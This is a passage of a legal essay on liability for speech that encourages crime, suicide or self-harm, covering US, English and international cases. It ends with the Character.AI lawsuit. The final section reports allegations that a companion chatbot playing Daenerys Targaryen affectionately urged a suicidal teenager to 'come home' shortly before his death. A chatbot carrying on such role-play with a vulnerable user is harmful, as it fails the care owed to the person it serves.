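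*First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, from the publishers' association IBPA, complained that the settlement ruled out an appeal and left a precedent that people could use in weaker cases. A Louisiana court had already cited the precedent when it let the suit over *Natural Born Killers* continue. In September 2000, a woman in Oregon sued Paladin over the same manual. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, she had survived an attempted murder that her former husband wanted so he could collect her life insurance, and her complaint listed 23 similarities between the attacker's actions and the book.

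### Critics and later law

*Hit Man* (Akselrud, 1999) argues that the court should have applied the *Brandenburg* test. It cites a 1982 Supreme Court case about a civil rights boycott in Mississippi, where a leader had warned that the community would "discipline" people who broke the boycott. The Court protected the speech, partly because nothing unlawful had followed immediately. But the leader was making a heated political appeal, not teaching anyone how to attack boycott breakers. The case supports a strict test for advocacy, but doesn't show that the same test covers technical help.

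In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Fagan (2000) would allow suits over manuals like *Hit Man* only if the publisher actually intended to assist crime. That would protect a chemistry publisher who knows a few readers will misuse a textbook. It would also make liability depend on a state of mind that most publishers, unlike Paladin, would never admit.

The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that the Supreme Court had never squarely addressed the general question of information that helps criminals. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2004), he would protect most of it. One exception, as Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading* explains, is speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime. This exception wouldn't cover Paladin, which knew nothing about Perry. But Volokh separately considers information with very few lawful uses, which is closer to Luttig's fourth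 ground.

Congress has also treated what a speaker knows about the recipient as important. Part of a federal explosives law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb while knowing that this person intends to use it for a violent federal crime (Volokh, *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*).

The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by falsely promising that they could become citizens if an American adopted them as adults. A jury convicted him under a law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to live in the country illegally. He argued that the law was invalid because its wording would also cover a minister who welcomed undocumented people into a congregation.

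By seven votes to two, the Court upheld the law by reading "encourages or induces" narrowly. Justice Barrett held that the words have a specialised meaning in criminal law, covering only soliciting or helping with a particular unlawful act with the intent to bring it about. The minister would therefore be safe. Justice Jackson, in dissent, objected that the majority had rewritten the law, and that ordinary people reading its text would still be afraid to speak.

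*Hansen* supports Luttig's view that intentional help with a crime isn't protected just because it consists of words. It also shows how important it was that Paladin conceded it intended some of its readers to commit murder. Under Barrett's reading, a publisher that only knew they would do so would not have "encouraged" them. But Hansen dealt with his own customers, and the Court didn't consider a book with thousands of unknown readers. It remains unclear whether a publisher who hopes that some reader will kill somebody intends a specific enough crime.

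## What does the law say about encouraging one particular person?

When a speaker urges one identifiable person to die, the intended target is clear, unlike in the case of Paladin, which never met most of its readers. But American prosecutors face another problem. Suicide is generally not a crime, so urging someone to do it isn't inciting "lawless action" in the sense of *Brandenburg*. Courts in Massachusetts and Minnesota responded to this differently. English law avoids the problem by making it an offence in itself to intentionally encourage suicide.

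### A telephone call in Massachusetts

Conrad Roy was 18 when he died by suicide in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17, and they communicated mostly by text message and phone. At first she urged him to get help, but in the weeks before his death she pressed him to go through with his plan and complained when he put it off.

Roy stopped during the attempt and got himself out of danger. The trial judge found that Carter, who was on the phone, then told him to go back. According to Courthouse News, the judge also found that she knew of Roy's "fears, doubts, and fragile mental state" and that he followed her instruction. She didn't call anyone for help.

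Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which in that state includes causing a death through wanton or reckless conduct. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2016), the state's Supreme Judicial Court let the case go to trial because it found probable cause to believe that the "coercive quality" of her words had overwhelmed Roy's will.

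Carter chose a trial without a jury, and the judge convicted her in 2017. He found that Roy had broken the chain of events when he stopped and that Carter's instruction started it again, so he did not treat the weeks of text messages as the cause of death. The judge also held that Carter had a duty to get help because she had helped to put Roy in danger.

The same court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). Carter's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protected her words. Justice Kafker replied that the state was punishing her for recklessly causing a death, even though she did so by speaking. He distinguished her case from honest conversations about the end of life, such as one with a mature adult who is terminally ill and has already decided to die. Her lawyers also objected that nobody had recorded the call and that the main evidence of what she said was a text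 she sent to a friend two months later. The court found that other evidence, including phone records, sufficiently supported the text.

The judge sentenced Carter to two and a half years, of which she had to serve 15 months. In January 2020 the US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, and she left jail the same month. Massachusetts prosecutors later brought a similar charge against Inyoung You, a former college student who had sent her boyfriend a long series of abusive messages before he died by suicide. She pleaded guilty in 2021, and the judge gave her a suspended sentence and probation, so no appeal court had to decide how widely *Carter* applies.

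A defender of the choice view would object that Roy had planned his death and made the last decision himself, but he had also just decided to live. Still, nobody has a reliable way to measure whether one person's words overpowered another's will, and the test would be much harder to apply if Roy had never stopped his attempt.

### Two strangers on suicide forums

William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, looked for people who had posted on suicide websites. He pretended to be a young female nurse who was also suicidal, won their trust and encouraged them to kill themselves. He falsely promised to do the same and tried to persuade them to let him watch by webcam.

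One of them was Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old Englishman who had been ill for years. Melchert-Dinkel gave him practical instructions. Drybrough wavered. In his last message he apologised and wrote that he was "just not there yet", and he died four days later. Another was Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada. Melchert-Dinkel repeatedly tried to replace her plan with his own, but she kept to hers and died in March 2008.

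Minnesota had a statute that seemed to cover all of this. Anyone who intentionally "advises, encourages, or assists another" in suicide could go to prison for up to 15 years. A trial judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of advising and encouraging both victims. The Minnesota Supreme Court, in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), reversed the convictions. Justice Anderson first rejected three arguments that the First Amendment didn't protect such speech at all:

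- **Speech integral to a crime.** Minnesota had repealed its law against suicide in 1911, and suicide was also legal in England and Canada. The state answered that the speech was part of the crime of assisting suicide. Anderson called this circular, because the statute didn't require any physical help and the speech was itself the supposed crime.
- **Incitement.** Since suicide was lawful in all three places, Melchert-Dinkel had not urged anyone towards "lawless action", however imminent the deaths were.
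- **Fraud.** He had lied constantly, but the exception for fraud concerns lies that gain the speaker something of value, such as money or a job.

The state could still defend its law by showing that it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Anderson accepted that preserving life was such an interest, so the question was how much speech each verb covered. He read "assists" as giving a person what they need to die by suicide, which goes well beyond expressing a moral view or offering comfort. Words can do this if they contain instructions. The court upheld the ban on assisting but struck down the bans on advising and encouraging because they would also make general discussions of suicide criminal, as Bloomberg Law's *Helping Someone Kill Himself Is Illegal* (2014) explains.

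Anderson's reliance on the word "another" is open to criticism. He took it to mean a specific individual, not the public at large, and used it to show that the ban on assisting was narrow. But "another" is also the object of "advises" and "encourages", so on that reading those bans shouldn't cover public debate either. His conclusion is easier to defend with an example of private speech. A woman who tells her dying father that she would understand if he chose to end his life is speaking to one person, and some prosecutors might call that encouragement. The legislature could have protected her by writing a narrower law that covered only malicious pressure, and the ruling doesn't clearly forbid such a law.

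The case went back to the trial judge to decide whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted anyone. Justice Page dissented on this point. According to *Faribault, MN, Nurse's Conviction for Advising Suicide Online Reversed*, he thought the judge had already considered assistance and deliberately left it out of the findings. Later in 2014, the judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel again, of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's, and he spent about six months in jail. In 2015 an appeal court upheld the conviction for assisting and reversed the one for attempting to assist. In *FEN v State* (2016), the Minnesota Court of Appeals again upheld the ban on assisting suicide, in a case against an organisation that a jury had convicted of it.

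### Can both decisions be right?

Differences between the laws resolve much of the conflict. Minnesota's statute singled out speech for its content, and a prosecutor didn't have to show that the encouragement had any effect. Manslaughter law applies to anyone who recklessly causes a death, whether by driving, firing a gun or speaking, so it would probably pass Kramer's test for laws that restrict speech.

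The facts of the two cases also differ. Carter gave an order during the attempt, and the judge found that Roy obeyed it. Four days passed between Drybrough's last message and his death, and Kajouji rejected the plan that Melchert-Dinkel pressed on her. A Massachusetts prosecutor would have struggled to prove that Melchert-Dinkel overpowered either victim's will.

But the courts' reasons are harder to reconcile. If it is circular to call speech "integral" to a crime that consists of that same speech, the objection also applies to a manslaughter committed by telephone. Kafker's best answer is that Massachusetts didn't create the crime of manslaughter to punish opinions about suicide, but Anderson could not say that about a statute on advice and encouragement.

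The two approaches also leave different gaps. The instruction to Roy to go back was probably the most dangerous sentence in either case, but it gave him no information or equipment, so a Minnesota prosecutor would have had difficulty calling it assistance. In Massachusetts, someone who spends months urging a desperate person to die does not commit manslaughter if that person survives.

### Speech to a person and speech about her

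Most abusive messages don't lead to a death, and American law treats them mainly as harassment. Volokh (2013), in *One-to-One Speech vs. One-to-Many Speech*, noted that harassment laws used to cover unwanted communications to a particular person, such as telephone calls. Legislators and judges have increasingly extended them to speech about a person, even when other people may want to hear it. Volokh thinks the First Amendment generally protects speech about a person unless it falls within an established exception such as libel.

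Suppose a man sends his former wife fifty emails calling her a bad mother. She is their only reader and has told him to stop. A court order to stop would protect her without preventing anyone else from hearing him. If he published the same complaint on a blog, a ban would also keep it from readers who might find it useful or persuasive. *The Value of the One-to-One vs. One-to-Many Line* (Volokh, 2025) argues that this difference explains why telephone harassment laws, do-not-call registries and many restraining orders are constitutional.

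Volokh argues that unwanted speech to one person is easier to restrict because it is unlikely to do anything but offend. His argument applies only when the speech has a single listener who does not want to hear it. This limits its use in the suicide cases, where none of the victims had asked the speaker to stop. Roy loved Carter, and Drybrough and Kajouji thought they were writing to a sympathetic nurse. To apply a law that protects only unwilling listeners to these cases, one has to argue that despair or deception had undermined the victims' consent.

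The line can also be hard to draw online. Weinstein (2021), in *The Federal Cyberstalking Statute, Content Discrimination and the First Amendment*, disagrees with Volokh's view that the First Amendment generally prevents governments from punishing one-to-many harassment. A public post may still be meant for one particular reader. A man who writes "she should do everyone a favour and die" on a page that his former wife checks every morning is addressing her, though anybody can read it. A ban on such posts need not deprive other readers of much, but a rule that let courts guess the intended reader of every hostile post would threaten much ordinary criticism.

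### Insults and threats

The Supreme Court had drawn a similar line for insults. In 1968 Paul Cohen walked through a Los Angeles courthouse in a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the military draft, and a judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail. The Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Justice Harlan wrote that the slogan was not "directed to the person of the hearer", since nobody in the corridor could reasonably have taken it as a personal insult. He added that people who disliked it could look away.

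A state can't necessarily punish an insult just because it was sent in a private message, even though the recipient has to read at least some of the message before she can look away and has good reason to take the insult personally. The exception for "fighting words" mainly covers insults likely to provoke an immediate fight, so it seldom applies to two people typing in different cities.

Threats have their own exception. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a Colorado singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he opened new accounts. Some messages implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him of stalking, and he received four and a half years in prison.

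The jury had been asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Justice Kagan wrote that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threats of violence. She argued that without such a rule, people would avoid lawful speech for fear that a jury might misread it. She did not require proof that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone. Incitement needs a stricter test because it is closer to political protest.

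Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented because she thought it was enough that a reasonable person would understand the words as a threat. Justice Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough in this case, but stressed that Counterman had repeatedly forced his messages on one person. Like Volokh, she thought punishing such conduct endangered free speech less than punishing a single angry remark to the public.

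Telling someone to die is not always a threat. A threat warns of violence, usually by the speaker or the speaker's associates, whereas a person who urges suicide wants the hearer to act. Counterman's message telling Whalen to die frightened her partly because he seemed to know where she went. Someone who tells a stranger on another continent to die may only be expressing a wish. An American prosecutor may find that a message urging suicide is neither incitement, because suicide is lawful, nor a threat, because the sender doesn't suggest that anyone will attack the recipient.

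A fictional frame makes threats harder to identify. In 2012, while the rapper Jamal Knox was awaiting trial in Pittsburgh on drug and gun charges, he and a friend recorded a song about killing police officers. The lyrics named two officers who were due to testify against Knox and included a claim to know when their shifts ended. Someone put the song on YouTube, and prosecutors charged Knox with making terroristic threats and intimidating witnesses. He said he had been performing as a character and didn't mean the words literally.

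The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his convictions in *Commonwealth v. Knox* (2018). Chief Justice Saylor accepted that rappers often adopt a persona and exaggerate violence. But the song's detail about the two officers, together with the charges Knox was facing, persuaded him that it was a real threat. The jailer's remark about the user's brother, in the story about Mara, raised the same suspicion. Satirists often use real names too, so names alone don't settle whether a work is a threat. But Knox, unlike most satirists, was about to face his targets in court.

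### English law and the unknown recipient

Encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, although suicide itself is lawful. Parliament rewrote the section in 2009. A person now commits the offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide or attempted suicide, if they intend it to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

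Section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in force since January 2024, created a similar offence of encouraging serious self-harm. It applies across the United Kingdom and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers speech in person as well as messages and publications. Threats and other pressure count as encouragement. A person can also commit the offence by forwarding someone else's message or sending a link.

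Under both laws, the "other person" need not be anyone the speaker knows or could identify, and nobody has to come to harm. In England, someone who posts a sincere appeal for any reader to die can be guilty even if nobody reads it. In Minnesota, by contrast, Anderson took the similar word "another" to mean that a speaker must have a particular individual in mind.

| Law | Is encouragement enough? | State of mind | Particular recipient needed? | Must someone die or be hurt? |
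|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter in *Carter* | Only if it overpowers the person's will | Wanton or reckless | In practice, yes | Yes, die |
| Minnesota's statute after 2014 | No, only assistance counts | Intention | Yes | Yes, die |
| Suicide Act 1961 | Yes | Intention | No | No |
| Online Safety Act 2023, section 184 | Yes | Intention | No | No |

### How intent separates a drama from an offence

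The English offences don't require targeting, but nearly all novels and television dramas are lawful because their writers don't intend to encourage anyone. Without the intent requirement, the offences could cover some of these stories, since research on contagion suggests that some may be capable of encouraging a vulnerable viewer.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, tells online platforms in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* that moderators need reasonable grounds to infer intent, which is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Fictional descriptions of suicide, news reports, philosophical discussions and people's accounts of their own attempts will seldom provide such grounds. Even glorifying suicide isn't encouragement by itself, so Hume's essay would not be judged illegal.

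Ofcom makes two exceptions in its treatment of fiction. One is when someone presents a story as a source of instructions. The other is when "a fictional context is being used to obscure the intended meaning", for example when a man wants a woman to die and sends her a short story expressing that wish.

Writing in the second person does not prove intent either. According to Ofcom, telling somebody to kill themselves during a heated argument is unpleasant but usually not enough by itself to show that the writer meant it. Tasteless jokes are even less likely to show intent. But if a user has posted a credible statement that they are about to end their life, and another user replies that they should do it, moderators can reasonably infer intent. The main difference between the two cases is what the writer knew about the recipient.

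The law is less clear when a film-maker knows that a work will probably cause deaths. English juries may infer that a defendant intended a result if the defendant knew it was virtually certain. If the invented film in the earlier example reached 100 million viewers instead of 10 million, the expected number of deaths would be 20, and at least one death would be practically certain. A prosecutor might argue that the film-maker therefore intended to encourage suicide.

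The argument would probably fail, because the law requires an intention to encourage or assist, and knowing that some viewers will react badly is different from encouraging them. A prosecutor would also need the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent to bring a charge under the Suicide Act. But the example shows how heavily speakers rely on the intent requirement for protection once a law covers unknown recipients. The requirement also means that careless speakers commit no offence under the Act, however dangerous their words are, whereas Massachusetts can punish a reckless speaker if someone dies.

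The same requirement protects people who talk about their own self-harm. The UK government (2025) said that they will not be prosecuted if they don't intend to cause serious self-harm, so that people can keep discussing the subject openly. Not everyone was reassured, and an amendment debated in the House of Lords in March 2026 would have required official guidance on the offence, after consultation with self-harm charities, clinicians and lawyers (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

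### Prosecutions for encouraging self-harm

Tyler Webb, from Loughborough, found a vulnerable 22-year-old woman in an online forum about mental health. On Telegram, he repeatedly told her to injure herself and then to kill herself while he watched on video. She survived and reported him to the police. In May 2025, Webb admitted encouraging serious self-harm and encouraging suicide. He was sentenced to nine years and four months, beginning in a secure hospital. All but 14 months of the sentence was for encouraging suicide.

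*Prison term for 'legal first' prosecution* explains how the Crown Prosecution Service proved his intent. He had met the woman in a place where people discussed their mental health, so he knew she was vulnerable. She had injured herself at his request the first time they spoke, so he knew she might obey him. He then watched her attempt suicide and tried to make her do it again. Prosecutors argued that after this he could not claim to have been fantasising or role-playing. A recording of one call showed his persistence. Police said that he sought sexual gratification, but this motive was no defence, because a person can intend a death as a means to pleasure.

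Webb was the first person charged under section 184. Reports sometimes describe him as the first person convicted under it too, but this is doubtful, because the BBC reported in *Man who encouraged woman to kill herself sentenced* that cases brought after his had already concluded when he was sentenced.

At least one later defendant used threats rather than friendship. Elijah Palmer, a teenager linked to an online extortion network called 764, met his young victim on the gaming platform Roblox and moved the conversation to Discord. He blackmailed her into harming herself and sending him sexual images, and threatened her family. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teenager associated with online sextortion network jailed under Online Safety Act*, he pleaded guilty to several offences, including one under section 184, and received four years and nine months in custody in 2026. On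 Greenawalt's account, such threats have almost no claim to protection as speech.

*A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Olliers, describes another case in which the defendant used several online identities to manipulate victims and was sentenced to 20 years. A single offence under section 184 carries at most five years, so most of that sentence must have been for other offences or further counts.

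The Crime and Policing Act 2026 will replace section 184 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with an offence that also covers acts other than communications, such as giving someone an object to use. The new offence had not come into force by late August 2026. It keeps the five-year maximum sentence and the requirement of intent, and the recipient still need not be a particular person.

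## How have courts outside the United States judged songs, poems and broadcasts?

The intent requirement protects most writers under English law. A United Nations tribunal faced a harder case. Its judges decided that a songwriter had meant to spread hatred, and they heard that killers had sung his songs.

Simon Bikindi was one of Rwanda's best-known singers. Radio stations played his songs repeatedly during the 1994 genocide, in which Hutu extremists set out to destroy the Tutsi minority. In *The Prosecutor v. Simon Bikindi* (2008), the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) sentenced him to 15 years in prison for what he said over a loudspeaker, not for his songs.

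### Three songs and a loudspeaker

The prosecutors relied on three songs. Bikindi wrote the first in 1987 for a competition marking 25 years of Rwandan independence, and one of the six jurors who awarded it the prize later testified for the prosecution as an expert on its meaning. He wrote the other two in 1993. The lyrics were full of metaphors and written in a literary Kinyarwanda that some Rwandans found hard to follow.

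Bikindi said the songs were about peace and democracy. The judges answered that in Rwanda at the time, "peace" meant driving back a mostly Tutsi rebel army and "democracy" meant refusing to share power with Tutsi. They also considered how others used the songs. Presenters on the hate station RTLM explained these songs' message on air, but there was no evidence that they did so with his wedding songs. One witness had heard people with machetes singing one of the three songs. The judges concluded that Bikindi wrote the two later songs to encourage ethnic hatred, and that the broadcasts had "an amplifying effect on the genocide".

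They still acquitted him over the songs, for three reasons:

- **Content.** None of the songs was in itself a direct call for genocide, and the prosecutors had not proved that he wrote them to incite killing as well as hatred.
- **Dates.** The tribunal could convict people only for what they did in 1994, and Bikindi had written and recorded all three songs before then.
- **Distribution.** Nothing showed that he performed or distributed these songs in 1994, or that he had any influence over what RTLM played. He was abroad from 4 April until about 12 June, when much of the killing took place.

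The prosecutors argued that he had at least acquiesced in the broadcasts. The judges replied that acquiescence was not enough, and that he had no legal duty to stop a station from playing his music.

The dates and the lack of proof about distribution probably mattered more than the content of the songs. Bikindi also faced a charge of persecution, which can cover hate speech that doesn't call for killing. The judges acquitted him of that too, because prosecutors had not shown that he had any part in spreading the songs in 1994.

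Bikindi's loudspeaker announcements in late June 1994 were different. He made them while travelling along a country road in a convoy with busloads of militiamen. On the way out, he told the Hutu majority to rise up, search everywhere and spare nobody. On the way back, he asked people whether they had killed the Tutsi, whom he called "snakes". Music played between the announcements, including some of his own, but the evidence didn't show which songs.

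The judges found that Bikindi had urged a crowd to kill Tutsi at a rally, but because the rally was in 1993, they could use this only as evidence of his later intent. On appeal, his lawyers disputed the date of the drive. One of the two main witnesses said it took place the day before a local priest was killed, and defence evidence put the priest's death in April, when Bikindi was abroad.

The appeal judges upheld the conviction in *Simon Bikindi v. The Prosecutor* (2010). They reasoned that the witness had seen the drive himself but had only heard about the priest's death, so the trial judges could believe his account of the drive while doubting his account of the death. This is the weakest part of the case, because the witness was surer of the order of events than of the month, but the second witness also placed the drive in late June.

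Bikindi's lawyers asked for a lighter sentence because of his talent and his contribution to Rwandan culture. The trial judges thought his fame made the crime worse, since people were more likely to do what a star told them.

### When a coded call is direct

The tribunal convicted Bikindi of direct and public incitement to commit genocide. For this crime, the speaker must intend to incite others to genocide and must share the aim of destroying the targeted group, but nobody has to act on the words. The judges therefore didn't need to link any death to Bikindi's announcements, and the appeal judges rejected his argument that the absence of proven deaths should have reduced his sentence.

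"Direct" means more than a vague suggestion, but the speaker doesn't have to mention killing. Judges consider what the words meant in that language and culture, which party or community the speaker belonged to, who was listening, and what they understood. Bikindi's words on the return journey were grammatically a question, but the ICTR judges held that he was calling on people to kill, because anyone standing by that road in June 1994 would have understood him that way.

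The test comes from the tribunal's best-known trial, usually called the Media Case. The defendants were Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, who had helped found RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze, who edited the newspaper *Kangura*. The trial judges convicted all three in 2003. The killing had begun after the president's plane was shot down. The judges compared the downing of the plane to the trigger of a gun, and the station, the newspaper and an extremist party to its bullets.

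Four years later, the appeal judges quashed most of the convictions and reduced the sentences to between 30 and 35 years, according to *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007). *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al*, a summary by the Open Society Justice Initiative, which had intervened in the appeal, describes two of the errors they corrected. The trial judges had based convictions on speech from before 1994 and had blurred the line between hate speech and a direct call for genocide. The group says governments in Chad, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo had used the 2003 judgment to justify silencing journalists.

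The ICTR's appeal judges were strict about dates even when the words were explicit. Barayagwiza and members of his party had chanted that they should exterminate the Tutsi, but the judges found no proof that he, or anyone in his presence, had chanted this at a rally in 1994. They therefore could not base his conviction for instigating genocide on the chant, but they could base it on his supervision of roadblocks, where he told militiamen to kill Tutsi.

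A test that depends on context can be abused, because a government can claim that almost any criticism contains a hidden call to violence. Judge Meron warned in a partial dissent in the Media Case that loose definitions of incitement lead to the punishment of political dissent. The main safeguard is that prosecutors must also prove the speaker's genocidal intent, so an innocent remark isn't incitement even if extremists hear a code in it.

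The law professor William Schabas thinks prosecutors often choose the wrong charge. Schabas (2008) argued that once a genocide has happened, they should charge ordinary incitement, which does not have to be direct or public. A reader of his blog pointed out that prosecutors would then have to prove that the words contributed substantially to the crime. That might have been difficult in Bikindi's case.

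### A publisher and a broadcaster at Nuremberg

Incitement to genocide wasn't yet an international crime when the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. The judges instead considered whether two propagandists had committed crimes against humanity, and convicted one and acquitted the other.

Julius Streicher published *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic weekly. The tribunal considered 26 articles from 1941 to 1944, 12 of them by Streicher, that demanded the extermination of the Jews. It found that he continued to publish while knowing about the killings in the east. It convicted him in 1946, and he was hanged.

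Hans Fritzsche was a popular radio commentator who ran the radio division of the propaganda ministry. His broadcasts were antisemitic too, and blamed Jews for the war. But the tribunal found that he hadn't urged his listeners to persecute or exterminate Jews, and it found no evidence that he knew of the extermination. It concluded that he wanted to rouse support for Hitler and the war rather than incite atrocities. It acquitted him, although the Soviet judge dissented. A German court later sentenced him to nine years in a labour camp.

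Fritzsche probably reached far more people than Streicher, so audience size doesn't explain the different verdicts. Streicher explicitly demanded extermination and knew it was under way. The comparison is imperfect because the judges also thought Fritzsche too junior to have shaped propaganda policy. Years of broadcasts that blame a group for a nation's suffering may do more to prepare people for murder than one explicit article, but the Nuremberg judges had no separate offence for that kind of preparation.

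### Violent poems and a cartoon in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, decides whether a state was entitled to punish a speaker, not whether the speaker is guilty of a crime. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression only if its law provides for this and the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. The court can therefore weigh the danger of the words against the severity of the penalty.

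In Istanbul in 1991, Hüseyin Karataş, a psychologist, published a collection of poems about a Kurdish rebellion. Turkish courts convicted him of separatist propaganda and eventually sentenced him to just over 13 months in prison. In *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999), the European Court ruled for Karataş by twelve votes to five, although it accepted that the poems, taken literally, might seem to call for hatred, revolt and violence.

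The majority read Karataş's poetry less as a call to revolt than as an expression of deep distress. It considered his words less dangerous than the same words in the mass media, because he was a private individual and poetry reaches few readers. It also considered the penalty severe.

The first reason resembles the American court's view that listeners don't take Ozzy Osbourne's lyrics as commands. The second depends on facts that vary from case to case. Bikindi's lyrics were poetic too, but he set them to catchy tunes and radio broadcast them across Rwanda. The ICTR judges treated song lyrics like speeches, and remarked that stressing a song's popularity might only help the prosecution.

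A small audience also reduces the risk of some harms more than others. A rebellion needs many people, so a poem with 200 readers is unlikely to start one. But a poem that urges suicide could be dangerous with only one reader, especially if the poet chose that reader.

Denis Leroy, a French cartoonist, drew the attack on the World Trade Center for a Basque weekly on 11 September 2001. His caption parodied an advertising slogan, saying that "we" had all dreamed of this and that Hamas had done it. The paper printed the cartoon two days later. Despite the cartoon's artistic form, a French court fined him €1,500 for complicity in condoning terrorism.

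Leroy said he had meant to attack American power. In *Leroy v. France* (2008), the European Court unanimously held that the fine did not violate his freedom of expression. It thought he had gone beyond criticism and praised the violent destruction of his target, with no regard for the dead. It gave weight to the date and to the region's history of political violence, and noted that the fine was modest.

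The pronoun that mattered in this case was "we" rather than "you". The French appeal court had pointed out that Leroy identified himself with the attack by using it. He didn't ask readers to do anything, so the cartoon was praise rather than a directive. If he had published it ten years later and gone to prison for it, the European Court might well have ruled the other way.

### Praise that invites imitation

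In section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, the UK Parliament tried to define when praise becomes encouragement. The offence covers statements to the public that a reasonable person would probably understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism. Glorifying terrorism counts as indirect encouragement if the audience could reasonably infer that they should copy the conduct in present circumstances.

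A ballad celebrating Guy Fawkes, who plotted to blow up Parliament in 1605, praises a terrorist, but hardly anyone would infer from it that they should do the same today. A song praising last week's bomber, posted where his admirers gather, is much closer to the offence. Leroy's cartoon would be borderline, because a court would have to find that readers would see it as an invitation to do the same as well as a celebration.

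The Act doesn't require intent. A speaker who is reckless about encouraging terrorism can be guilty even if nobody acts on the statement, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. The offence is harsher on reckless speakers than the Suicide Act is, but it applies only to statements made to the public, while the Suicide Act also covers a private message to one person.

### The same words under the American test

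The last column applies the *Brandenburg* test for incitement, although no American court considered these cases.

| Speaker | Form and audience | Timing | What the words did | Result | Likely American result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streicher | Weekly newspaper | During the killings | Demanded extermination | Convicted | Doubtful |
| Fritzsche | National radio | During the killings | Spread hatred and war propaganda | Acquitted | Protected |
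| Bikindi's songs | Popular music on radio | Written before 1994, replayed during the killings | Encouraged hatred | Acquitted | Protected |
| Bikindi on the road | Loudspeaker, to people nearby | During the killings | Called for killing | Convicted | Punishable |
| Karataş | Poems with few readers | During a long conflict | Seemed to call for revolt | Punishment violated his rights | Protected |
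| Leroy | Cartoon in a local weekly | Two days after the attack | Praised the attack | Fine allowed | Protected |

Courts outside the United States differ from American courts more in their rules than in their results. Bikindi's announcements would meet all three American conditions, because he intended them to cause murder, wanted it to happen at once and spoke where it was likely. American judges would probably protect the poems too, but for a different reason. They would rely on the absence of any imminent crime, while the European Court relied on poetry's small readership and the prison sentence.

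American and British law differ most clearly on praise. In the United States, a person may celebrate a massacre and even say that others should imitate it some day. Under the British Act, saying that others should imitate it could be a crime, even if the speaker names no target or date.

The American test might miss a case like Streicher's. It is hard to call any single issue of his newspaper an incitement to imminent crime, because his readers could act on an article a week or a year later, or merely approve while others did the killing. The international judges could consider that the extermination he demanded was already happening and that he knew it.

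## How have courts treated chatbots that speak to users in character?

Unlike Bikindi and Streicher, who addressed crowds and readers they mostly didn't know, a companion chatbot answers one user at a time, often in the voice of a fictional character, and can draw on what that user wrote earlier. American courts have barely begun to decide how this affects liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's lawsuit over her son's death go ahead, but the parties settled before trial. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records published by an app maker.

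### A boy and a chatbot called Daenerys

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. Users of the app talk to "Characters", chatbots that play celebrities, invented people or figures from films and books. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts the events as Garcia alleged them, because at that stage the judge had to assume her allegations were true.

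Sewell talked mainly to chatbots that played *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He played roles too, under names such as Daenero, and the conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual. Within a few months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys chatbot. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, thought social media was causing his problems.

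On 23 February 2024 his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. Five days later he found the phone and promised the chatbot that he would come home to it. The chatbot called him Daenero and asked him to come home as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it affectionately asked him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

The chatbot's last messages were directives in a private conversation, but they didn't mention death. Within the story, the chatbot was asking a character to return to his queen. The tests for a failed fictional frame suggest a different reading, because Garcia alleged that her son was too young to understand that Daenerys wasn't real. He had also told the chatbot that the world he was in was cruel and that he would keep living to get back to her. A human partner who remembered that message would have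 had good reason to stop playing and ask what he meant by "home".

Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the company had claimed her son's last words as trade secrets. A company may hold the only complete copy of a private chat, whereas anyone can watch or listen to a disputed film or record.

### The company's comparison with Ozzy Osbourne

In October 2024 Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired the founders. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that the company cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on Osbourne's "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and that its lawyer wrote, "The medium makes no difference."

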